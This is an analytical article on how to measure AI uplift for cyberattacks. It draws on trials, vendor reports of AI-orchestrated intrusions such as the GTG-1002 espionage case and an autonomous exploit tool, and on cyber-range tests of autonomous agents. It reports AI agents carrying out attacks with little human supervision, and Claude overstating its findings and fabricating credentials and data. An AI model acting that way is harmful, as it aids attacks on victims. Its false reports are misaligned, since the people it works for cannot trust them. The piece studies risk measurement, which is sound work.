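A real attacker can choose the route on which AI helps most. As an invented example, suppose there are three ways into a company's network, with unaided success rates of 10%, 5% and 2%, and AI raises the last to 30% but leaves the others unchanged. A trial of only the first route would find an uplift ratio of 1. An attacker who can choose freely and knows which route is best would raise their success rate from 10% to 30%, a ratio of 3.

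The three chains in the RAND trial have this limitation. Almost everyone failed the harder ones, which matters for an attacker who needs to get into one particular well-defended network, but much less for one who can move on to an easier target, as many criminals can.

These trials can also be unrealistic. An expert whose team was preparing a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the team struggled to make the laboratory environment resemble the real cyber world. If it doesn't, the expert asked, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" In the laboratory biology trial, participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through the whole process. A trial that leaves out such steps can miss help that AI would give with them. It can also overstate the importance of gains on the remaining steps,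 if the missing steps are what would stop someone in practice.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on bottlenecks where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. This is a sensible way to choose among routes, but the right bottleneck may differ between an attacker who wants a first success and one who wants many more.

### Novices, experts and practice with AI

Critics of the laboratory trial argue that novices are the wrong people to study. They say experts benefit from a new model first, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. By the time a novice can complete a dangerous project with AI, people with partial expertise may have been using it for some time to fill gaps in their knowledge, so evidence of novice uplift would be a late warning. They also point out that some past attackers had training. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese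 cult that attempted biological attacks, had graduate degrees in science, and investigators believe that a senior biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 300 million people would contain about 300 of them, but a group of 200,000 people with biology doctorates would contain only 0.2 on average. Even a small increase in what novices can do could therefore matter. Critics can answer that each expert is more likely to succeed and could do more damage, and that the calculation assumes malicious intent is equally common in both groups. Novices are still a legitimate threat model, but these arguments justify studying experts too, and researchers shouldn't assume that a null result for novices holds for everyone else.

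Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to decide which characteristics of an attacker their volunteers should share, including experience with AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, yet 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded an image, even though the models could analyse photographs of their work. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used generative AI might show little uplift at first but succeed after six months of learning about it. Another distinguished how well people can use AI now from how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. Trials measure current ability, although safety decisions often depend on how well people will use the model later.

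The choice between novices and experts also affects which outcome is useful. Novices have plenty of room to improve on a completion score, so they are convenient for a trial that measures whether someone can do a task at all. Experts may already score close to the maximum.

Experts also vary so much in skill that two small groups may not be comparable. Critics of novice trials suggest a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar one without it, and half of them start with AI. This would compare each expert with themselves, but the study would still need to measure something other than whether they complete the tasks.

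## Reports of real misuse: many targets, little supervision

Participants in a trial work on the project they are given, but real attackers choose how many targets to pursue and how much to leave to an agent. AI developers and security companies sometimes publish their findings from investigating these attackers. Their reports are the best public evidence that people already use AI to attack many targets at once and let it work unattended. The reports are much less useful for estimating how much AI adds, because investigators see only part of an attack and cannot compare the attacker with a similar one who lacks AI.

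### The GTG-1002 espionage case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a person entered a target, and a framework built around Claude split the attack into small technical tasks for several agents. The agents worked until a person had to approve the next stage.

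The full report and Anthropic's shorter summary of the case contain more numbers than most field reports do.

| Quantity | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Targets | Roughly 30 |
| Confirmed intrusions | A "handful" |
| Share of tactical work done by Claude | 80–90% |
| Critical human decisions | Perhaps 4–6 per "hacking campaign" |
| Example 1: finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours of agent work, 2–10 minutes of human work |
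| Example 2: extracting and sorting data from a database | 2–6 hours of agent work, 5–20 minutes of human work |

The number of decisions is probably per target. Anthropic writes that operators began campaigns by entering a target, and that Claude kept a separate context for each active campaign, so a "campaign" seems to mean an operation against one target. The decisions included whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take. Even with six decisions for each of the 30 targets, the operators would have made only 180. They probably made fewer, since most of the attacks did not get as far as stealing data.

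The share of work done by Claude is harder to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the pace of activity, the volume of requests and patterns of use, all of which make an agent's contribution look large. An agent that runs a thousand scans while a person makes one decision has taken more than 99% of the actions, but we can infer little from that about how many hours of human work the agent saved.

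The two examples offer a rough check on Anthropic's estimate that humans contributed 10–20% of the total effort. If the agent and the person took turns, the person's share of the time was between about 1% and 14% in both examples. The overall share may be higher because the examples leave out the time people spent choosing targets and building the framework. The examples also allow a rough estimate of fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully busy, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the examples are typical.

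Anthropic also corrected its figure for speed. Its summary first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and the next day Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Either rate is too fast for someone typing commands, so the correction doesn't affect the conclusion that an agent was acting by itself. But an estimate of output based on the first figure would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds or more. Request counts are also a poor measure of output, because each request is a tiny part of an operation and an agent that keeps retrying a failed step makes many of them.

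Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. For example, it claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed to have found. Checking takes operator time, which reduces the number of targets one person can handle. A count of operations based on the agent's own reports would include successes that never happened.

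If a "handful" means four or five, the group succeeded against roughly 15% of its targets. Nobody knows what its success rate would have been without AI, so efficacy uplift could have been above or below 1. Anthropic banned the group's accounts over the ten days after it detected the activity, which may have stopped some operations before they succeeded or failed. In a trial, researchers would treat those operations as unfinished, but the published figures don't separate them from failures.

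### What 832 banned accounts add

One dramatic case may not show how most attackers use AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques involved, so the sample isn't representative even of the accounts Anthropic banned.

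The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model could contribute to the harm and through which interface, and up to 30 on actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If many accounts start just below a cut-off, a small change can also sharply raise the share above it. But the kind of help people asked for changed too. Requests related to building malware and phishing became less common, while requests for help inside a network the attacker had already entered became more common. This makes a real change in behaviour more plausible, though such requests were still rare. Only 54 of the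 832 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another within a network.

The number of techniques an account used predicted its score poorly. The correlation was 0.27, so technique counts explain only about 7% of the variation in scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. GTG-1002 used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, yet it received the maximum score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the high score to orchestration, meaning that the group had connected Claude to attack tools and let it link the stages, instead of asking it for advice or code.

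This result follows partly from the scoring, which gives the most interface points to agentic coding tools and programmatic access because they could automate actions. An attacker who automates a lot will therefore tend to score highly. The researchers also had no count of orchestration for the other accounts. Their explanation fits GTG-1002 well, but it is an interpretation of one case rather than a statistical finding about all 832.

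Despite these extra points, people who used only the chat interface had risk profiles statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used only programmatic access or agentic tools. Either the interface points made little difference to the total, or people who used chat scored higher on something else. The comparison may also have been too small to detect a moderate difference, because 80% of the accounts used Claude Code and at most about 170 did not.

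Participants in an uplift study may delegate little to an agentic tool even when they have one. Most of the people in this sample had such a tool, but few used it as GTG-1002 did. A study that compares a chat arm with an agent arm would therefore need to record what participants handed over to the tool. The 832 accounts also can't be treated as a count of attacks, because one person may have several accounts, a team may share one, and a risk score doesn't measure the number of victims.

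### How far Anthropic and Google disagree

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers across Google's products and investigations, described AI misuse in increasingly strong terms during 2026. In February, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) credited AI with "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. By May, GTIG described an "industrial-scale application" of generative models.

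The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and other companies' tools. Its main case came from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then assembled a set of agents there. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reports that the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions to plan, build and run a credential-theft campaign in under six hours. The agents ran the scans, fixed errors and switched network addresses without manual intervention, and the campaign collected thousands of credentials from third parties.

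Six hours is a short time to go from a plan to a working campaign, but the timing seems to have started after the initial break-in. A study that included the break-in would record a longer time for the same attacker. The number of operations could also be much smaller than the thousands of credentials, because one badly protected server can hold many credentials. The same problem affects another of Google's September findings, a server that managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Nobody can turn that total into a rate without knowing how long the secrets took to accumulate or how many victims were involved.

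In the same edition, Google's analysts wrote that they had not yet observed attackers using "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". Ten months earlier, Anthropic had announced what it believed was the first documented large-scale cyberattack executed "without substantial human intervention".

These statements conflict less than they seem to. GTG-1002's operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, so their system was not fully autonomous, and Anthropic itself called Claude's fabrications an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Google must also have meant something stricter than agents working unattended for a while, because agents did that in its own six-hour case. CyberInsider takes Google's statement more narrowly still, to mean systems that find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities from start to finish. Under that reading the statements hardly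 conflict, since Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as relying mostly on existing open-source tools, with little advanced exploit development.

The companies do differ in emphasis. Anthropic called its case a "fundamental shift", while Google described "a gradual maturation of tradecraft". They also had different evidence. Anthropic could see what the operators asked Claude to do and when they stepped in. An incident responder usually works from traces on the victim's systems, which may not show whether a person or an agent gave a command. So Google could have investigated attacks as autonomous as GTG-1002's without being able to tell how autonomous they were.

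Google's statement was out of date by November 2026. In that month's edition, its analysts reported that attackers were automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time", as Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) recounts. The analysts had found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update to look for the flaw that the update fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it.

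Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first time her team had identified an attacker automating the whole sequence to gain access to organisations. The server also held data stolen from victims. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations were affected or explicitly establish that one of the tool's exploits led to the thefts. There is therefore stronger evidence that someone built and ran such a system than there is about what it achieved.

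The tool also exploits flaws that a software company has fixed but some users have not yet patched. If CyberInsider's narrower reading of the September statement is right, Google still hasn't reported the kind of system it said it had not seen. For a study of delegation, it is more useful to know which decisions a person made, and how long the agent worked between them, than whether an investigator called the attack autonomous.

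### Parallel agents and counts of output

An attacker can run many agents at once without attacking many victims. In May 2026, the security company Sophos found an attacker using about 12 AI agents on a device inside a customer's network. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) explains that the agents had separate roles, such as managing test machines, writing documentation and testing malware against security products. They produced nearly 80 software modules covering more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. Sophos announced the findings in July and called the case one of the first provable demonstrations of attackers actively using AI to drive their operations.

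All 12 agents were working on one development project. They reduced the one-off effort of building tools rather than the effort needed for each further target. The same operator later deployed ransomware and stole data, so the tools went into real use, but Sophos's figures do not show how many more victims the operator could reach because of them.

Sophos estimates that the agents turned weeks of work into days. This is closer to an uplift ratio than anything in the GTG-1002 case, but the analysts estimated how long a human developer would have needed rather than measuring it. A person still reviewed the results between rounds. According to the agents' documentation, they had almost complete success against the security products, but Sophos found that the evidence did not fully support this, much as Anthropic had found with Claude's claims.

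Other reports give the number of victims. In August 2026, an attacker exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management product. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* cites the monitoring company GreyNoise, which said the campaign began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. The attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and compile a list of targets. But attacks that spread to many victims with little effort are much older than generative AI, so we can't tell from the number alone how much AI contributed.

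Vanderlee told Information Age that the wider reach of attackers' campaigns "will likely compensate for any decreases in success rates". The risk models include this case, in which volume uplift more than offsets a fall in efficacy. Her statement is a forecast, and Google has not published the numbers of attempts and successes needed to test it.

Success rates could also fall. Google found that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. After updates for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. Anyone counting exploits written instead of systems breached would have recorded a surge in output.

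Before-and-after comparisons of output are rare, and the clearest comes from propaganda. In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia that began using a language model to write its articles. They found that the site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of topics after it adopted the model. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study therefore measured both volume and something close to efficacy, while none of the hacking cases include both measurements.

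Comparing the site with its own past removes many of the differences between one group of propagandists and another. But other things may have changed at the same time, such as its budget, its staff or the news it wanted to exploit. The number of articles per site also doesn't measure output per person, because a site that doubles both its output and its staff produces no more per person than before.

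### Which gains each report documents

The table separates the three gains that single-task designs tend to miss. "No figure" means the published accounts give no usable number, not that there was no gain.

| Case | Volume | Parallelism | Unattended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | Roughly 30 targets, a handful of intrusions | Several targets at once | Hours of agent work between human decisions |
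| 832 accounts (Guru and colleagues) | No figure; counts accounts and techniques | No figure | Described for GTG-1002 only |
| Six-hour credential theft (Google) | Thousands of credentials; no number of operations | No figure | Scanning, fixing errors and switching addresses |
| exploit_agent (Google) | No figure | No figure | From a software update to a launched exploit |
| PaperCut attacks (GreyNoise) | Hundreds of organisations | No figure | No figure |
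| STAC6994, the 12-agent case (Sophos) | Nearly 80 modules; no number of attacks | About 12 agents on one project | Rounds of testing, with human review |
| Propaganda site (Wack and colleagues) | Articles before and after adopting AI | No figure | No figure |

GTG-1002 is the only case with evidence of all three. Investigators also had the most direct view of the attacker's instructions to an AI model in this case, so other attackers may have worked similarly without anyone being able to document it.

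### Missing measurements

None of these reports gives the operator hours needed to calculate throughput. Anthropic mentions several human operators and documentation that let one take over from another, but it doesn't say how many there were or how long they worked. If three people each spent 40 hours on GTG-1002's 30 targets, they handled one target per 4 hours of human work, but if ten people each spent 160 hours, they handled one per 53 hours or so. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the published figures don't rule out either.

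The reports mostly leave out failed attempts as well. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 is a partial exception, because it gives approximate numbers for both targets and intrusions. The hundreds of victims in the PaperCut attacks could be most of the organisations the attacker tried or a tiny fraction of them. Incident responders are especially likely to miss failures, since organisations usually call them after an attack has succeeded. An AI developer can see failed attempts in its own records, but it often can't confirm what happened on the victim's systems.

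There is also no unassisted comparison. Anthropic says that Claude's work would have taken a human team "vast amounts of time", which is plausible but can't be the denominator of an uplift ratio. Such a comparison is becoming harder to find in the field. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, investigators could compare today's attackers only with those of earlier years, who had different tools and faced different defences. A trial can still assign people to an unassisted group.

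A developer can usually see only how its own models are used. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so its estimate of the human share may be missing work that the operators did by hand or with another model. Other attackers do combine models. Google found one China-linked group switching between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, and exploit_agent was connected to several commercial models and some local ones. No single developer would have seen all the work in either case. Google's incident responders can look beyond one provider, but they see less of what the attacker asked each model to do.

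Published cases include only the attacks that somebody detected. Sophos could prove that AI was involved only because the attacker left the development framework on a device Sophos could examine, and it believes that AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security company can show. Fast, noisy attacks are easier to catch, so published cases may exaggerate the typical attacker's output while understating how many attackers use AI. The companies that publish these cases also have a commercial interest in the subject. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* announces the November findings and promotes the company's AI security products in the same few paragraphs. That interest is a reason to give more weight to specific counts than to claims about a new era, though it doesn't make the findings false.

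Field reports can still help researchers make a trial more realistic, for instance when deciding how much AI use to allow. In September, Google's analysts called the cost of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers. But some attackers avoid this cost by breaking into other organisations' cloud accounts. Mandiant saw cases in 2026 where the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and thieves resell such access cheaply. A trial that gives each participant a modest AI budget could therefore underestimate the output of an attacker with stolen access.

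## Tests of AI agents working without a human

Field reports show that attackers hand work to AI agents, but rarely show how often the agents fail or what each success costs. Researchers can measure both by giving an agent a test target, letting it work without help and recording how far it gets. Such a test can show how much work an operator could hand over and at what price, but it can't produce an uplift ratio by itself because it has no group of unaided people for comparison.

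### RAND's retest with a coding agent

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues published a retest of the challenges from RAND's human trial. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour with prompts that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge.

The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is plausible, but they ran the agent themselves instead of recruiting new novices. They also acknowledge that some people would find even installation daunting.

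At least three changes could explain the improvement. The models were newer, they could run commands instead of only giving advice, and the human supervised the work instead of doing it. Delegation may explain much of the gain, but researchers would have to change one thing at a time to find out, for example by giving new participants the 2026 models through a chat window.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

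*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much the model and the interface each matter. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

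ARTEMIS consists of a supervisor that assigns work, sub-agents that carry it out, and a module that checks findings before submission. Lin and colleagues tested one configuration with only OpenAI's GPT-5 and another with a mixture of models. They scored every participant on the difficulty and severity of the vulnerabilities found.

| | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | ARTEMIS, mixed models | Professionals, average |
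|---|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 11 | 11 | 7.1 |
| Valid findings | 6 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Total score | 53.2 | 95.2 | 61.2 |
| Cost per hour | $18 | $59 | $60 (typical rate) |
| Approximate cost per valid finding | $30 | $66 | $87 |

The last row shows each hourly cost multiplied by ten hours and divided by the number of valid findings. The comparison is rough because some professionals may have worked less than ten hours, and the agents' costs exclude the work of building ARTEMIS.

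The mixed configuration's score placed it second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. But two professionals found 13 valid vulnerabilities each, so the configuration would have come third on a simple count of valid vulnerabilities. The $18 an hour highlighted in the paper's abstract was the cost of the GPT-5 configuration, which beat only five of the professionals. The second-placed configuration cost about as much per hour as a human tester.

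GPT-5's score varied widely with the software around it. It scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in a research agent called CyAgent. On Cybench, the set of contained security puzzles, ARTEMIS and CyAgent did about equally well with GPT-5, solving 48.6% and 45.9%. They probably differed more on the large network because pursuing many leads for hours helped more there. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. Changing the models inside ARTEMIS also made a large difference, so both the model and the interface could have contributed to RAND's result. The study has only one score for each agent, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

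ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and 2.82 on average. When a scan turned up something interesting, it could send a sub-agent to investigate while the rest of the work continued. One professional, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server but never returned to it. All the sub-agents worked on the same network in one engagement, so their parallel work doesn't show how many separate targets a person could handle.

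A researcher watched ARTEMIS at all times, ready to stop it, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. They were there for safety rather than to steer the agent, but an attacker who had to watch an agent this closely would save little time.

### How far a larger budget takes an agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far agents can get alone on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for attack and defence exercises. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

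AISI varied the number of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) each agent could use. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of this limit, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI found no sign of a plateau. The operator could get this gain by raising the limit, without any extra skill.

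Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of the corporate attack with 10 million tokens. With 100 million, it averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The extra 90 million tokens therefore added only about six steps. If another tenfold increase added the same number, a billion tokens would give about 22 steps, still well short of the full 32. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens.

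A bigger budget can increase output per hour of operator time even when it reduces output per dollar. This may suit an attacker if the sums are small. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85.

The number of steps completed is an imperfect measure of progress. The best run in the seven-model study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to about 20 hours. In the industrial scenario, the most recent models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

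Agents began to complete whole ranges within months. Mythos Preview was the first to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step range, in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had also finished Cooling Tower, the industrial range. By August, four closed models and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had finished The Last Ones, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

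| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July–August | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
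| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The December results come from Zero Energy, a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its designers did not deliberately plant a route to compromise. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out one run that an infrastructure problem cut short.

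Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models would get the same yes/no score, though the newer one could get through nearly three times as many networks in the same period. Ten GPT-6.2 agents working at once would average about one network every hour and a half. That assumes every network is as easy as this one and the operator can start the runs and check the results quickly enough, neither of which AISI tested.

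### Repeated attempts

An agent that usually fails can still be useful to an attacker who can run it again. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the 3-in-10 success rate of the first Mythos Preview test, five parallel runs would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of at least one success.

| Success rate per run | At least one success in five runs | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
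|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 22 |
| 3 in 10 | 83% | 7 |
| 6 in 10 | 99% | 3 |

Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%. The chance of at least one success in five runs could therefore be as low as 29% or higher than 99%.

Researchers can reasonably assume that repeated runs on the same range are independent if they restore the network each time. That assumption is much less safe for an unfamiliar network. An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts across many networks might have a 30% chance against each of them. Or it might always break into three in ten and never into the rest, in which case an agent given five attempts at an unfamiliar network would still have only a 30% chance of breaking in at least once.

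A model that gets stuck in one run may get stuck at the same step in others. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether such stalls reflect a missing skill or difficulty sustaining a long plan. If the model lacks the skill for the next step, further runs will mostly stop there too, but if it has trouble sustaining a long plan, another run might go better.

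Attempts on the same target can also affect one another. In RAND's retest, one model used the progress another model had already made on a system, which saved time and money. Later attempts can therefore be more likely to succeed than the formula implies. On a monitored network, an early attempt could alert the defenders and make later ones less likely to succeed.

These complications matter less to an attacker who wants many victims and doesn't care which ones. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the outcomes are related. An attacker who makes one attempt on each of fifty networks, with an average success rate of 30%, can expect 15 successes.

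How much a low success rate restrains an attacker depends on the consequences of each failure. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* uses cost per success as its main measure because it covers attackers who can retry without consequence and need to succeed only occasionally. Most of the web challenges its agents solved cost less than $10 per success, excluding the cost of developing an agent. According to SC Media, each success typically cost 2 to 2.5 times as much when the agents had to search a broad set of systems instead of starting from a defined entry point. Tests that direct an agent to the right place can therefore make attacks look cheaper than they would be in practice.

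If a run costs $85 and succeeds 30% of the time, the average cost per success is about $283. If each attempt also uses up $5,000 worth of stolen accounts and servers, the cost per success rises to about $17,000, and raising the success rate becomes far more valuable. AISI estimates that a run with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19, so an attacker could buy about 71 runs for the price of one with Opus 4.6, but they would be of little use if the model has almost no chance of finishing.

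Detection can limit an attacker even when attempts take little effort or money. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, a 50% chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out permanently, and a 20% chance of failing unnoticed. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually get in 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 37.5% of the time, only slightly more than the 30% chance from a single attempt.

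The company that provides the model might also notice repeated attempts and ban the account. It can't do this when an open-weight model runs on someone else's computers, so Kimi K3's one success in ten is more worrying than the same rate would be for a model that the company hosts.

### Targets that do not respond

The main limit of these tests is that almost none include defenders who try to stop the agent. Sperisen and colleagues say that contained challenges and passive ranges may soon be too easy to be informative, and call for tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive tools, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alerts. It also contains an intentional attack path, and the agent starts with access to the network, so the results don't cover breaking in.

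More realistic tests have only partly removed this limit. ARTEMIS worked on a live network, but the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond. A configuration error also let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

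Tests on passive targets probably overstate the volume of attacks an agent can carry out more than its chance of one careful success. An agent can try thousands of actions on a passive network without penalty, and an operator can start a dozen such agents at once. On a monitored network, each extra action gives defenders another chance to notice the agent. If they block it halfway through, a person may also have to decide what to do next, which reduces the time the agent can work unattended.

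Adding defenders makes a test more complex and expensive, and the result depends on how good they are. An agent that gets past a tired analyst on a night shift may fail against a well-staffed team. Defenders can also use AI, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone don't measure any help it gives them.

Still, many real networks may be closer to these passive targets than to well-defended ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reports that he also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks by themselves.

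## Experiments that count output over a fixed period

Tests on cyber ranges show how far an agent gets by itself, but an operator's output also depends on how well that person sets up the work, checks it and moves on to the next target. Researchers can measure that output by giving people a fixed period and a supply of work, then counting what they finish. Most such studies cover ordinary jobs like advertising and programming. They are useful models for a misuse trial, and they also show several ways a count can mislead.

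### The NeuroGrid contest

The largest comparison in cybersecurity comes from a 72-hour competition that the training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025. Teams tried to solve up to 36 challenges. Some worked without AI, while others directed AI agents. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, published in March 2026, compares the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted at least one challenge.

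According to the report, 46% of the human-only teams and 73.3% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, a ratio of about 1.6. (The report's count for the AI-assisted teams, 87 out of 120, gives 72.5%, not 73.3%.) A single-task design would produce this kind of result, but the contest also measured how many challenges the teams solved and how fast.

| AI-assisted teams relative to human-only teams | All teams | Top 10% | Top 5% |
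|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | 1.69 times |
| Speed | 1.4 times | 2.9 times | 4.1 times |

The speed figures compare median solve times among teams that solved each challenge, so 1.4 and 4.1 are not gains in output. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI-assisted teams as marginally slower on average across all solving teams, but in the report they were 43% faster. Both could be true if a few AI-assisted teams took a very long time, which would raise the average more than the median, but the article doesn't define its measure.

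Hack The Box compared solve rates by dividing the share of AI-assisted teams that solved each challenge by the share of human-only teams that did, then averaging these ratios across challenges. This can exaggerate the difference in total output. Suppose 60% of AI-assisted teams and 30% of human-only teams solve an easy challenge, and 10% and 2%, respectively, solve a hard one. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, but the AI-assisted teams solve only about 2.2 times as many challenges per team.

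The report's other figures allow a rough estimate of total output. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI seem to have solved 27% of the challenges on average (about ten), and those without AI 16% (about six). Including the teams that solved nothing, the averages are about 7.0 and 2.7 challenges, so AI-assisted teams solved roughly 2.7 times as many.

The limited supply of challenges may partly explain why the best teams gained more in speed than in output. The top human team solved all 36, so working faster could not have raised its score. The top AI-assisted team solved 32, and there were three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved. For teams near the top, the count therefore depended more on which hard problems they could solve than on how much work they could get through.

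None of these ratios is a causal estimate, because teams chose whether to use AI, and those that made the effort to connect agents to the contest may have been more skilled or committed. The report doesn't give team sizes or hours worked, so readers can't calculate output per person or per hour. If the top 5% means 5% of each group, the 4.1 figure is based on about six AI-assisted teams. Hack The Box also sells training, and the report advises employers to buy more of it.

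### Advertisements made in 40 minutes

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) avoided self-selection by randomly assigning people to work with an AI agent or another person. Their 2,234 participants had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. The agent used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad.

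People with an AI partner each submitted 50% more ads than people with a human partner. The published totals imply about 5.8 ads per person with AI and 3.9 without it. But each human pair made between seven and eight ads together, more than one person working with an agent. Designers of a misuse study also have to choose carefully between measuring output per person and output per team, particularly if some operators work in groups.

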